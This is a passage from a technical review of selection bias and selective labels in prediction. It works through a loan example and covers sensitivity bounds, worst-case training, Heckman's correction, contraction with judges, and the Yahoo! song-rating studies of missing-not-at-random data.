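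1/Γ ≤ s(x, 1) / s(x, 0) ≤ Γ.

By the odds formula, the true odds then lie between the odds in the training data divided by Γ and those odds multiplied by Γ. For the loans, the odds of default in the training data are 1/7. With Γ = 3, the true odds are between 1/21 and 3/7, so the default rate is between 4.5% and 30%.

This calculation uses only the accepted cases, so it works for truncated data too. If the bank also knows that it rejected 280 people, it can combine the two sets of bounds. A rate of 4.5% would mean 45 defaulters among 1,000 applicants, but 90 have already defaulted, so the range becomes 9% to 30%.

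| Γ | From the loans alone | With the rejected applicants counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 8.7% to 17.6% | 9% to 17.6% |
| 2 | 6.7% to 22.2% | 9% to 22.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% to 30% | 9% to 30% |
| 5 | 2.8% to 41.7% | 9% to 37% |

When Γ is 1, outcomes are missing at random and the range is a single number. Setting Γ above about 4.1 does not narrow the worst-case bounds, because the counts already rule out a stronger filter. The true rate of 30% is at the edge of the range for Γ = 3, because the officers accept repayers exactly three times as often as defaulters. An analyst who chose Γ = 2 would therefore get a range that excludes the true rate.

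The analyst can't choose Γ from the records alone, because loan worlds A and B produce the same records even though the selection ratio is 1/3 in A and 1 in B. The choice requires judgement about how the officers work. Goetghebeur and colleagues suggest asking experts in the field for plausible limits on a similar ratio. They also prefer to show the estimate for each value of the ratio, instead of averaging over a prior as a Bayesian might.

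Analysts who don't want to commit to one value of Γ can ask how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose again that the bank loses money on any group with a default rate above 20%, and is considering lending to everyone with this file. A default rate of 20% is odds of 1/4, which is 1.75 times the odds in the training data. The plan is therefore safe only if the officers accept repayers at most 1.75 times as often as defaulters. Someone who has watched the officers work may be able to judge whether this is plausible without knowing the exact ratio.

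Recorded features can also serve as a benchmark for an unrecorded influence. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, do this for estimates of the average effect of a treatment when some outcomes are missing. They imagine a hidden factor that influences both the outcome and whether it's observed, and show that

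|bias| ≤ S × C_Y × C_S.

The data determine the scale S. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the hidden factor explains, and C_S measures how strongly the factor affects selection. Researchers have to judge C_Y and C_S themselves, but they can leave out a recorded feature, such as education, to see how large the two numbers would be for a hidden factor like it.

Bjelac and colleagues apply this to the wage gap between women and men in the 2016 American Community Survey, where some employed people did not report their wages. Their data cover 372,728 people with a high school degree and 297,178 with a college degree. For college graduates, a standard method that ignores the missing wages gives an estimate that women earn about 9% less than comparable men. Their method, which corrects for recorded differences in who reports wages, gives an estimate of about 12%.

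A hidden factor could make the 12% gap disappear only if it explained at least 6.3% of the remaining variation in both wages and selection, and affected the two in the combination that most distorts the estimate. They consider this implausible, because none of the recorded features is that influential. Leaving out marital status, the most influential group of features, changes the estimate by only 0.55 percentage points.

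This is good evidence that a gap exists, although a weaker hidden factor could still change its size. The analysis also assumes that the hidden factor is unrelated to gender once the recorded features are fixed. The benchmark is less convincing for the bank, because the bank might learn more about an applicant from an interview than from any single entry in the file.

### Training a model for the worst case

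Bounds describe what the bank doesn't know, but a predictor usually has to give one number for each applicant. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, train a model to do as well as possible under the least favourable filter within a limit. They compare the acceptance rate for each outcome with the average acceptance rate at the same x:

1/Λ ≤ s(x, y) / s(x) ≤ Λ.

They call this Γ-biased sampling, but this section uses Λ to avoid confusion with the limit above, which compares the two outcomes with each other. In the loan example, the average acceptance rate is 72%. The rate for repayers is 1.25 times the average and the rate for defaulters is the average divided by 2.4, so Λ must be at least 2.4.

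Since s(x, y) / s(x) equals q(y | x) / p(y | x), the limit puts each true probability between q(y | x) / Λ and Λ × q(y | x). With Λ = 2.4, the default rate is between 5.2% and 30%. Worst-case training looks for the prediction that minimizes the largest expected loss over all rates in this range.

Under the Brier score, a default produces a larger loss than a repayment whenever the model predicts less than 50%, so the opponent chooses the highest default rate, 30%. The best prediction against that choice is also 30%. In world A, this prediction has a lower expected loss than the usual 12.5%, but in world B it has a higher one.

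The prediction of 30% is correct in world A, but the model reached it by moving towards 50%, where the Brier score is the same whichever outcome occurs, and not by learning the default rate. With Λ = 4 or more, it would predict 50% in both worlds, which protects against every filter but would be useless to the bank. An analyst who wanted to limit the error caused by not knowing the filter, rather than the total loss, would choose the middle of the range, 17.6%.

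For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, the opponent's best strategy has a simple form. With Λ = 3, it triples the weight of the quarter of outcomes at each x on which the model's losses are largest, and cuts the weight of the rest to a third. Sahoo and colleagues build this into training by replacing the ordinary loss L with

L / Λ + (1 − 1/Λ) × a(x) + (Λ − 1/Λ) × max(L − a(x), 0).

Two neural networks train together on the filtered data. One makes the predictions, and the other learns a(x), the cutoff above which a loss counts as one of the largest at that x. If the networks are flexible enough, the developer doesn't need to know the mix of features in deployment, as long as the training data includes every kind of case that occurs there. With a simpler model, such as a straight line, the developer has to weight the training data to match the deployment mix.

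The limit applies separately at each x, which matters because an opponent that could also change the mix of features would put more weight on people whose outcomes are hard to predict, and the model could do little to improve those predictions. When Sahoo and colleagues tested training against such an opponent on hospital data, it behaved much like ordinary training.

The hospital data covered 19,571 intensive-care patients, and the models used 20 measurements and personal characteristics recorded on the first day to predict how long each patient would stay. Sahoo and colleagues resampled the training data so that the chance of inclusion depended on the length of stay, over-representing common lengths in one version and rare ones in the other. As they raised Λ from 2 to 16, their models' errors grew on the biased data and shrank on the original data.

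Their second test used real selection. They trained models to predict a score for anxiety and depression from 1,121,213 responses to a US online survey with a response rate of 2–10%, and tested them on 423,807 people from a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Raising Λ at first made predictions worse for the online respondents and better for the telephone respondents. When Λ became too large, predictions got worse for both groups.

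This is encouraging, but the telephone survey is an imperfect substitute for the whole population. More than half of the people contacted did not respond, and Sahoo and colleagues had to estimate respondents' scores from a different mental health question. They also needed data from outside the filter to see when Λ had become too large. A developer with only the online survey would have to choose Λ by judgement, as with Γ.

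### Bounding and comparing the performance of models

A hospital with an existing model may want to know how badly it could perform elsewhere. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on a model's average loss in a wider population. The method assumes that selection depends only on variables recorded in the training data, such as income, education and disability. The developer needs to know the distribution of some of these variables in the wider population, but only the averages and spread of the others.

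Suppose the developer has full national data on income and education, but not on disability. The method first weights the patients so that income and education match the national figures. It then raises each patient's weight to the highest value that any possible disability status would justify, so the weighted average loss is an upper limit on the true loss. If the developer doesn't know which other variables affect selection, the method looks for recorded variables that help explain the difference between the training data and the national averages.

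Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in the *All of Us* programme. They simulated selection into a smaller data set, trained models to predict health outcomes, and compared the limit with each model's actual loss on all the participants. The limit held in 97% of the tests. On average, it exceeded the actual loss by 0.06 in log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The next best method produced a figure at or above the actual loss in 82% of the tests, allowing for a small tolerance. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other methods estimate the loss itself, and a good estimate should often fall slightly below the true value.

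They also tested the limit on real selection, using records from a single Boston hospital for training and *All of Us* as the wider population. For models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the limit was close to the actual loss. But the limit isn't guaranteed to hold when selection also depends on something missing from the training data, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant.

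Sometimes the bank only needs to know which of two decision rules is better. This can be easier than measuring the performance of either one, because both are judged against the same unknown outcomes. Suppose one rule predicts repayment for everyone with this file, and another predicts default for a random 30% of them and repayment for the rest. If the default rate is p, the first rule's error rate is p and the second's is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is larger whenever p is below 50%. The first rule is therefore better at every default rate consistent with the records, which is 9% to 37%, even though the two rules' ranges of possible error rates overlap (9% to 37% for the first and 33.6% to 44.8% for the second).

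*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for two groups. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. This measure of fairness depends only on the decisions, so the missing outcomes don't affect it. The paper gives a test of whether some way of filling in the missing outcomes would make the existing rule efficient, meaning that no other rule could be better in one respect without being worse in another. If none would, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result is so far theoretical, but it could matter in US employment discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether an employer could have used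 a less discriminatory selection procedure that served its purposes equally well.

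## What extra knowledge makes the base distribution recoverable?

Based on the loan records alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 9% to 37%. To narrow this range to one number, the bank needs something more. It might know how its officers choose, have information about the people they rejected, know what kind of curve the outcomes follow, or employ several officers who choose differently. Each of these supports a method for recovering the rate, but most of the methods give an equally precise answer when what the bank believes it knows is false.

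### A known filter

If the bank knows s(x, y), it can recover the base distribution by dividing the filtered distribution, p(x, y) s(x, y) / Z, by s(x, y) and normalizing. In practice, an analyst gives each training case a weight of 1 / s(x, y), a method called inverse-probability weighting. A case that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the data counts as ten, because it represents itself and nine similar cases that stayed out. In the loan example, the 630 repaid loans have a weight of 1/0.9 and count as 700, while the 90 defaults have a weight of 1/0.3 and count as 300, so the weighted default rate is 30%.

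Only the relative weights matter, so the method works on truncated data too. It is standard in survey research, where statisticians often draw the sample themselves and know each person's chance of inclusion.

A bank usually has to estimate the weights, and its records show only the overall share accepted among applicants with the same file. Weighting every loan by 1/0.72 turns the 630 repaid loans into 875 and the 90 defaults into 125, which leaves the default rate at 12.5%. These weights correct for selection on recorded features, but not for selection on an impression that nobody wrote down. The bank could instead guess how much more often its officers accept repayers than defaulters, but a wrong guess would give a wrong default rate, and the loan data would not reveal the mistake.

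Weighting cannot recover cases that had no chance of selection, and it gives erratic estimates when the chance is very small. If the officers accepted only 1% of future defaulters, the bank would expect three defaults, each with a weight of 100. Two defaults would give an estimate of 22%, and four would give 36%. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail on selective labels even when everything relevant is recorded.

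### A known cutoff on the outcome

Some filters remove every case on one side of a cutoff, which makes weighting impossible. The analyst can still recover the relation between features and outcome by assuming a shape for it. In the truncated regression model that Daskalakis describes, outcomes follow y = θ·x + ε, where θ is an unknown set of slopes and ε is bell-shaped noise. A case enters the data with a known probability φ(y). The recorded outcomes at x then have the distribution

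q(y | x) = p_θ(y | x) φ(y) / s_θ(x),

where s_θ(x) is the chance that a case with features x survives the filter. Ordinary regression ignores the filter, and so leaves out the denominator, which changes with θ.

Simulation avoids the need to calculate the denominator, which can be hard. The analyst starts with a guess at θ. For each recorded case, a program keeps x and draws new outcomes from the current model until one passes the filter. If the recorded outcomes tend to exceed the simulated ones when x is large, the program raises the slope. It repeats the process until no systematic difference remains. According to Daskalakis, the error shrinks with more data at the best possible rate, provided typical cases in the training set had a fair chance of passing the filter.

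One demonstration uses data on American professional basketball players since 2000, in which taller players score fewer points per game. When the data were limited to players averaging at least eight points, ordinary regression showed points rising with height. Truncated regression, which was given the eight-point rule, showed them falling again. The corrected line describes professional players, not people in general, because the model accounts for the eight-point rule but not for the much stricter selection into the league.

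The same problem once misled economists who studied earnings using a survey of families with incomes below 1.5 times the poverty line. They found that education strongly affected earnings but that IQ and training had little effect. Hausman and Wise showed in 1976 that the income limit had distorted these results.

Knowing the selection rule is not enough to recover the base distribution without an assumption about the population's shape. Suppose the rule drops every outcome below zero, and the recorded outcomes follow the right half of a bell curve centered at zero. If the population follows the whole curve, half of it is missing and its average is zero. If the population contains only these positive values, nothing is missing and its average is about 0.8 of the full curve's standard deviations above zero. Both populations would produce the same recorded data under this rule.

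### Simulating the filter

A selection process may be simple enough to program even when it is too complicated for a usable formula. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) put the filter inside a simulation. Their program draws parameters, such as how easily an infection spreads, from a prior and simulates a population with them. It then keeps only the data researchers would have recorded. A neural network trained on many such runs learns to infer the parameters from the filtered data. Given real data, it produces an approximate posterior for the parameters of the unfiltered population.

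One of their applications is a study of how Covid spreads within households. The study enrolled a household only if a child there had already tested positive, so the researchers knew the filter. On simulated data with this kind of enrolment, a standard Bayesian method that assumed random enrolment gave biased estimates, while the network recovered the true parameters.

They also estimated the share of people in Munich who had Covid antibodies, using a five-round study with a growing number of missing test results. The network and inverse-probability weighting gave similar estimates in the first two rounds. In the third round, the network's estimate was 6.0% and the weighted estimate was 6.7%. In the fifth, they were 11.7% and 11.2%. The network was more accurate on 1,000 simulated data sets, but those were filtered in the same way as its training data. The true figures for Munich are unknown,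 so the real data can't show which method was more accurate.

Arruda and colleagues argue that their checks can detect a wrong filter. They use a classifier to distinguish pairs of real data and inferred parameters from simulated pairs, and a score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance. In a long-running heart study in which some patients died before their dementia could be diagnosed, the score was close to 1 when the simulation left out these missed diagnoses and about 0.65 when it included them.

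The check can detect a wrong filter only if that filter would produce different data. Simulations of loan worlds A and B would both match the bank's records, so a network trained on world B would estimate 12.5% and pass the check. Arruda and colleagues suggest treating unknown parts of the filter as extra parameters with their own prior. Where the data can't determine these parameters, the answer still depends on that prior.

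### Data on the excluded cases

Unfiltered data on other variables can sometimes repair filtered data on the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues consider a variable c, or a set of variables, that is on record both for the selected cases and, together with x, for the whole population. Their Theorem 2 states that if outcome and selection are independent once x and c are fixed, then

p(y | x) = Σ q(y | x, c) p(c | x),

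with the sum running over the values of c. The filtered data supply the first factor and the population data supply the second.

Suppose the loan officers had noted whether each of the 1,000 applicants made a good or bad impression. They accepted everyone who made a good impression and one in eight of the others, chosen at random.

| Impression | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults | Default rate among the accepted |
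|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 680 | 680 | 60 | 8.8% |
| Bad | 320 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 90 | 12.5% |

The formula gives 0.68 × 8.8% + 0.32 × 75% = 30%, the true rate. The bank has to know that 68% of applicants made a good impression, which it could not learn from notes on the borrowers alone, because 94% of them did.

The calculation relies on the officers having chosen the 40 at random. If they had telephoned employers first and picked the most reliable people, the other 280 might all have defaulted. The true rate would then be 37%, but the formula would still give 30%. If the officers had rejected everyone who made a bad impression, the bank would have no loans from which to estimate the 75%.

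The set c doesn't have to contain everything that influences selection. In one of the paper's causal graphs, two variables drive selection and one can't be measured. Measuring the other, plus a third variable that affects the outcome, is enough to break the connection between outcome and selection. Another theorem reduces the search for a suitable set to a single test on the graph. The graph has to come from knowledge of how the officers work.

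### A known base rate

If the filter depends only on the outcome, one number from outside can undo it. The filter then multiplies the odds by the same factor at every x, and the base rate reveals this factor:

s(1) / s(0) = (odds of the outcome in the filtered data) / (odds of the outcome in the population).

In Kraus's invented population, 1,000 people in a million have lung cancer, so the odds are 1 to 999. The case-control study described earlier has 500 people with lung cancer and 4,995 without, so its odds are about 1 to 10, higher by a factor of 100. Among smokers in the study, the odds of lung cancer are 400 to 2,997. Dividing these odds by 100 gives the correct risk, 0.13%.

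The correction fails badly if the filter also depends on the features. In the earlier example, 30% of the 1,000 branch applicants and 20% of the 1,000 online applicants would default. The base rate is therefore 25%, but only 16.25% of the loans made end in default. A bank that knew the base rate and assumed that selection depended only on the outcome would multiply all the predicted odds of default by about 1.7. It would then predict 20% for branch applicants and 30% for online applicants, the reverse of the true rates. Its average prediction would still be almost exactly 25%, so comparing that average with the base rate would not reveal the mistake.

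### Heckman's correction

James Heckman's correction of 1979 needs neither the acceptance rates for each outcome nor a base rate. It models the decision and the outcome together and assumes that their unrecorded parts follow a joint bell curve. Suppose the bank wants to predict the profit on a loan. The officers accept an applicant if z·γ + v > 0, where z contains recorded variables and v is their private impression. The profit is x·β + e, where e is everything the file does not explain. If v and e are correlated, accepted applicants have unusually high values of e, and their average profit is

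x·β + κ × λ(z·γ).

Here κ is the covariance of v and e, with v scaled to have a standard deviation of one. The inverse Mills ratio, λ(t), is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is larger when the officers are more selective. If they accept 50% of people like this applicant, λ is 0.80. At 72% it is 0.47, and it approaches zero as the acceptance rate approaches 100%.

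The correction has two steps:

1. Use all the applications, including the rejected ones, to estimate how z affects acceptance. The usual tool is a probit model, a regression for yes/no decisions that assumes a bell-shaped v. Its estimates give a value of λ for every borrower.
2. Regress profit on x and λ among the borrowers. The coefficient on λ is an estimate of κ, and the coefficients on x are now free of selection bias.

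For example, suppose applicants with identical files arrive on quiet days, when officers accept 72% of them, and on busy days, when they accept 50%. The average profit is €193.50 per loan on quiet days and €259.60 on busy days. Profit differs by €66.10 and λ by 0.33, so κ is about 200. On quiet days λ is 0.4675, and subtracting 200 × 0.4675 from €193.50 gives €100, the average profit per loan the bank would make if it lent to all these applicants.

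This works because the kind of day affects the decision but not the profit. If busy days attract better customers, the method will attribute their higher profits to the officers' judgement. The answer also depends on assuming a bell curve, because the bank has never accepted more than 72% of these applicants and has to extrapolate to 100%. If the officers' impressions were spread evenly between two limits, with profit rising steadily with the impression, the correct extrapolation would be a straight line and the answer would be €109.

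Without a variable that affects selection alone, λ depends only on x and is often nearly linear in x over the range of the data. The second regression can then distinguish λ from x only by λ's slight curvature, which comes from the assumed bell shape. If all the files are the same and there is only one kind of day, λ is constant and the regression can't separate its effect from the intercept.

### When the cutoff itself is unknown

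Assumptions about shape can also reveal where a filter cut the data. As an earlier section explained, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis recover a bell curve truncated to an unknown region, if the region's boundary is not too complicated. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, extend the range of regions that an algorithm can handle in reasonable time. Their result covers any region built from a fixed number of straight cuts, if it contains at least a fixed share of the population. The algorithm first finds a rough reference distribution, then works out which region the filter kept by comparing where that distribution and the data have cases. This leaves only the easier problem of known truncation.

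The middle stage is an example of learning from positive samples, in which the learner sees only cases inside a region and has to find its edge. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews when this is possible without knowing the population. A cautious learner accepts only points that lie in every permitted region containing all the recorded cases. If the permitted regions are intervals on a line, it accepts the interval from the lowest to the highest recorded value, which approaches the true interval as data accumulate.

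The approach fails even when the region is everything on one side of a straight line in a plane. Suppose the recorded cases lie around a circle. A line could cut off any one of the small gaps between neighbouring cases, and the recorded cases would look the same whether that gap held half the population or nobody. If the learner excludes all the gaps to be safe, it will wrongly exclude most new cases from the rest of the circle.

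Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the learner a second sample, from a reference distribution that covers whatever is common in the population. The learner looks for a region that contains nearly all the recorded cases and as few of the reference cases as possible. It then repeats the search on the part of the space still in doubt, and keeps only the points accepted in every round. The guarantee fails if the reference distribution lacks some kind of case that is common in the population.

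The same idea can be used to test whether a sample has been truncated at all. The test needs examples from the untruncated distribution, or one close to it, and no test can succeed if the filter removes almost nothing. The test also assumes that the filter keeps everything inside some region and nothing outside it. Loan officers accept some repayers and some defaulters with the same file, so their decisions don't define such a region.

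*Identifying Selection Bias from Observational Data* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2023) needs no second sample because it assumes that the population is symmetrical. Suppose a school has 840 test scores. The scores between 40 and 60 are balanced around 50, but 160 scores are above 60 and none are below 40. If the original scores were symmetrical, about 160 scores below 40 are missing. For data with several features, the paper's program looks for a rotation that maps the data onto themselves as closely as possible. Some rotated points land where there are no data, and the program draws a straight boundary between these points and the real ones. The theory requires that the filter removed less than half of the population.

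If the population itself was lopsided, the method will infer missing cases that never existed. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken also note that every distribution on a line without gaps has some symmetry of its own. One can always swap its lowest tenth with its highest tenth, its second-lowest with its second-highest, and so on. The truncated scores have such a symmetry too, so if every symmetry were allowed, nothing would look missing. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which symmetries to consider.

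### Overlapping samples

Several filtered samples can together determine a base distribution that none of them could determine alone. Suppose two lenders draw on the same population of borrowers, but one lender's archive contains only small and medium losses on loans, and the other's contains only medium and large ones. The first archive has 300 small losses and 600 medium ones, a ratio of 1 to 2. The second has 200 medium losses and 600 large ones, a ratio of 1 to 3. Because both archives include medium losses, the two ratios can be combined. Small, medium and large losses occur in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6, so two-thirds of all losses are large.

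This is a simple case of a model that Yehuda Vardi published in 1985. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, apply it to machine learning. Sample k has a known weight function ω_k(z), which gives the relative chance that a case z enters it. The overall share of the population that it keeps, Ω_k, is unknown. If sample k makes up a fraction λ_k of the pooled data, each pooled case gets a weight proportional to

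1 / Σ λ_k ω_k(z) / Ω_k,

where the sum runs over the samples. The shares Ω_k have to be consistent with the distribution that results from these weights, which gives one equation for each sample. The equations fix the shares up to a common factor, and this factor doesn't affect the relative weights.

The samples must together cover the whole population, and overlaps must link them all, directly or through other samples. Laforgue and Clémençon prove that, under these conditions, learning from the reweighted data is about as fast as learning from unfiltered data. The filters can depend on the outcome, as they do in the two archives.

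The proof requires known weight functions, and Laforgue and Clémençon leave the case of approximately known filters to future work. They defend the requirement by arguing that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of the filter. Mistakes about a filter can greatly change the estimate. If the second lender had recorded only half of its medium losses, the true ratio of medium to large losses would be 2 to 3, and half of all losses would be large rather than two-thirds.

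### Decision-makers of differing leniency

A bank may not know any officer's filter, but it may know that it assigned applicants to officers at random. Suppose a strict and a lenient officer each see 1,000 applicants whose files are identical. Both accept everyone who makes a good impression. The strict officer also accepts one in eight of the others, and the lenient officer accepts half of them. This time, neither officer records impressions.

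| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 720 | 840 |
| Defaults | 90 | 180 |
| Rejected | 280 | 160 |
| Worst-case bounds on the default rate | 9% to 37% | 18% to 34% |

In world B, the lenient officer's 840 loans would have led to about 105 defaults, so her 180 defaults rule it out. Because the assignment was random, both groups of applicants have the same underlying default rate, so the narrower range of 18% to 34% applies to everyone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) derives the tightest bounds of this kind for any number of decision-makers, and trains classifiers to do well in the worst case within them.

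Getting a single number requires a further assumption. A loan officer who accepted everyone would reveal the default rate directly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* applies this idea to courts in New York City, where judges were assigned to defendants almost at random. A judge who released nearly everybody would show the average risk of misconduct before trial among all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so the study estimates the average from how misconduct varies with judges' release rates. With this average for each group, the study can compare how often judges release white and Black defendants who pose the same risk. Unlike many methods of this kind, it does not assume that judges would rank defendants in the same order.

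In the loan example, the lenient officer accepts 120 more applicants than the strict one and has 90 more defaults, a rate of 75% among the additional borrowers. If the 160 people she rejects also defaulted at this rate, they would add 120 defaults, for a total of 300 in 1,000. This is the true rate, but only because everyone who makes a bad impression in the example has the same risk. If the lenient officer had rejected the riskiest of them, the extrapolation would be too low.

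Chen and colleagues study a formula that avoids extrapolation. For a yes/no outcome and two officers, it is

p(1 | x) = (difference in defaults per applicant) / (difference in acceptance rates).

In the example this is 0.09 / 0.12, or 75%, far above the true 30%. The formula measures the risk of the applicants the officers disagree about. It gives the right answer for all applicants only if how often the officers disagree about a kind of applicant is unrelated to the risk of that kind. This would be true if the lenient officer accepted an extra 12% of all applicants, whatever impression they made. Chen and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, and call the assumptions needed for exact recovery too strong. Officers are likely to disagree most about doubtful cases, so the bounds are safer.

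### Contraction

Sometimes the aim is only to find out whether a model would decide better than people do. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction for this purpose. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail to return. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, an analyst would proceed as follows:

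1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since all their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk and remove the 200 with the highest risk, leaving 700.
3. Count the failures among those who remain, say 80, and divide by the lenient judge's 1,000 cases.

The resulting failure rate is 8%, compared with 10.5% for the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison is fair if the two judges saw similar defendants, which random assignment ensures. If the strict judge had received more dangerous defendants, the model would look better than it is.

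Contraction can't test release rates above the lenient judge's 90%, and it tests the model only on people whom a judge has already screened. Suppose the model, ranking all 1,000 defendants by itself, would put 40 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed among its safest 700. It would then release them instead of 40 people it released in the test, 10 of whom failed to return. Its failure rate could be anything from 7% to 11%, depending on how the 40 jailed people would have behaved if released, so it might do worse than the strict judge. The method is therefore most convincing when the model would also detain nearly everyone the lenient judge detained.

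De-Arteaga and colleagues instead rely on agreement among several decision-makers. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method fills in the missing outcomes as bad. This makes up for a lack of overlap by trusting the experts where they agree. But if all the loan officers reject applicants from some group out of shared prejudice, the method will label those applicants as defaulting, even those who would have repaid.

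### Where the deciding information comes from

Loan worlds A and B produce the same records, so a method that returns 30% in world A and 12.5% in world B must use information from outside those records. This information is obvious when the bank has to supply a filter, a base rate or notes on everyone who applied. When a method relies on a bell curve or a symmetry, the extra information is an assumption about people who are not in the data.

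The bank also needs outside knowledge to draw conclusions from the two loan officers' records, because both officers' loans are filtered data. Their combined records would look the same if both officers chose at random and the lenient one happened to see riskier applicants, with a default rate of 21.4% compared with 12.5% for the strict officer's applicants. The bank can rule this out only if it knows how it assigned applicants to officers, which the loans and rejections don't show.

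## What was found when the excluded outcomes were measured?

The most direct way to learn what a filter hides is to collect the missing outcomes. Researchers have asked people to rate songs they would not have chosen to rate, and chemists have run reactions under randomly chosen conditions. At least one lender has made loans without screening the applicants. Hospitals can't give everyone an invasive test, but they can see which untested patients fall ill. The bail studies discussed earlier have no such data, so they used the records of lenient judges to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved. Where the missing outcomes are available, they show that some filters ruined a model's predictions and others did little harm.

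### Songs that listeners would not have rated

LaunchCast was Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. For three weeks in 2006, a link in the player invited American listeners to take part in a study. Participants rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, and could hear a 30-second clip of each song before rating it. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given while using the service normally. Of the 35,786 participants, 5,400 had enough earlier ratings for the comparison.

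High ratings were much rarer for the random songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both by choice and as a random song, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so participants had not simply become stricter for the study.

Participants in the study also reported how often they rate songs they hear. For songs they love, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute this pattern to the service's design. Rating a song was the only way to hear it more or less often, so listeners had little reason to rate songs they found acceptable.

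Because the random ratings show how common each opinion really is, the researchers could measure the filter directly. They set aside 400 participants and calculated, for each star value v,

chance that a rating of v is on record = (share of all listener–song pairs with a recorded rating of v) / (share of random ratings equal to v).

| Listener's opinion of the song | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
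|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rating is on record | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was about 20 times as likely to have been recorded as a two-star opinion. One-star opinions were also rarely recorded, although listeners said in a survey that they usually rate songs they hate. The likely reason is that the survey asked about songs people hear, and a station that follows its listeners' ratings seldom plays them songs they hate. The filter therefore depends on both which songs the station plays and which of those the listener chooses to rate.

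An analyst can use these rates to correct the records by the weighting method described earlier. Suppose half of a song's recorded ratings are five stars and half are two stars. Dividing each half by the chance that such a rating is recorded gives a ratio of 4.4 five-star ratings to 91 two-star ratings. About 95% of listeners would therefore give the song two stars, although its recorded average is 3.5.

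Marlin and colleagues then trained models on about 218,000 ratings that listeners had chosen to give and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The basic model groups listeners with similar tastes. Without a correction for the filter, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. With the measured rates, the average error fell by 41%, to 0.71 stars. Those rates came from about 4,000 random ratings, ten from each of 400 people, while the training set was more than fifty times as large.

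Making the uncorrected model more complex by adding groups of listeners improved its fit to the training ratings but slightly increased its error on random songs.

The researchers also tried to learn the filter and the listeners' tastes together. This was more accurate than ignoring the filter but much less accurate than using the measured rates, even when they started from those rates and gave them a lot of weight. The procedure kept settling on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. This can happen because, as earlier sections showed, the chosen ratings can fit a wrong combination of tastes and filter as well as the right one.

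*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009), a follow-up with 15,400 listeners, tested each model on two sets of held-out ratings. The model that ignored the filter was the most accurate on songs that listeners had chosen to rate, but two models that allowed for the filter were clearly more accurate on randomly selected songs. A developer with only the usual held-out ratings would have picked the wrong model, as the bank did in the earlier Brier score example.

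The songs in the study were a random sample from the list, but the listeners were volunteers. The results may not extend to people who would never click on such an invitation, or to obscure songs, since every song on the list already had at least 500 ratings.

### What later corrections achieved on the same ratings

The Yahoo! ratings became a standard test for methods that correct for selection in recommendation systems, and *ConAlign* (2026) still uses them. It also uses ratings from a study in which 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 picked at random, and data from the Chinese video service Kuaishou, which inserted random videos into users' normal feeds.

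*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) tested about twenty existing corrections, none of them fitted to random ratings. On the Yahoo! data, an uncorrected neural network reached an AUC of about 0.68, and most corrections reached 0.69 to 0.70. The paper's own method reached just over 0.71. Like Heckman's correction, it assumes that unrecorded influences on whether a user rates an item and whether they like it follow a joint normal distribution.

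On the other two data sets, the standard weighting correction made almost no difference. On the coat data, the network's AUC was 0.758 with the correction and 0.762 without it. On a set of 4.7 million viewing records, which covers nearly every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, the AUC was 0.836 with the correction and 0.835 without it.

These gains are much smaller than the 41% reduction in the original study, partly because the two figures measure different things. The original study measured errors in stars, and a model trained on ratings that users chose to give predicts too high a rating for nearly every song. The AUC ignores such errors as long as the songs are in the right order. An earlier section showed that selection on the outcome alone preserves the order, and the selection of songs seems fairly close to that case. The newer methods also lacked the random ratings that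 made the first correction so effective.

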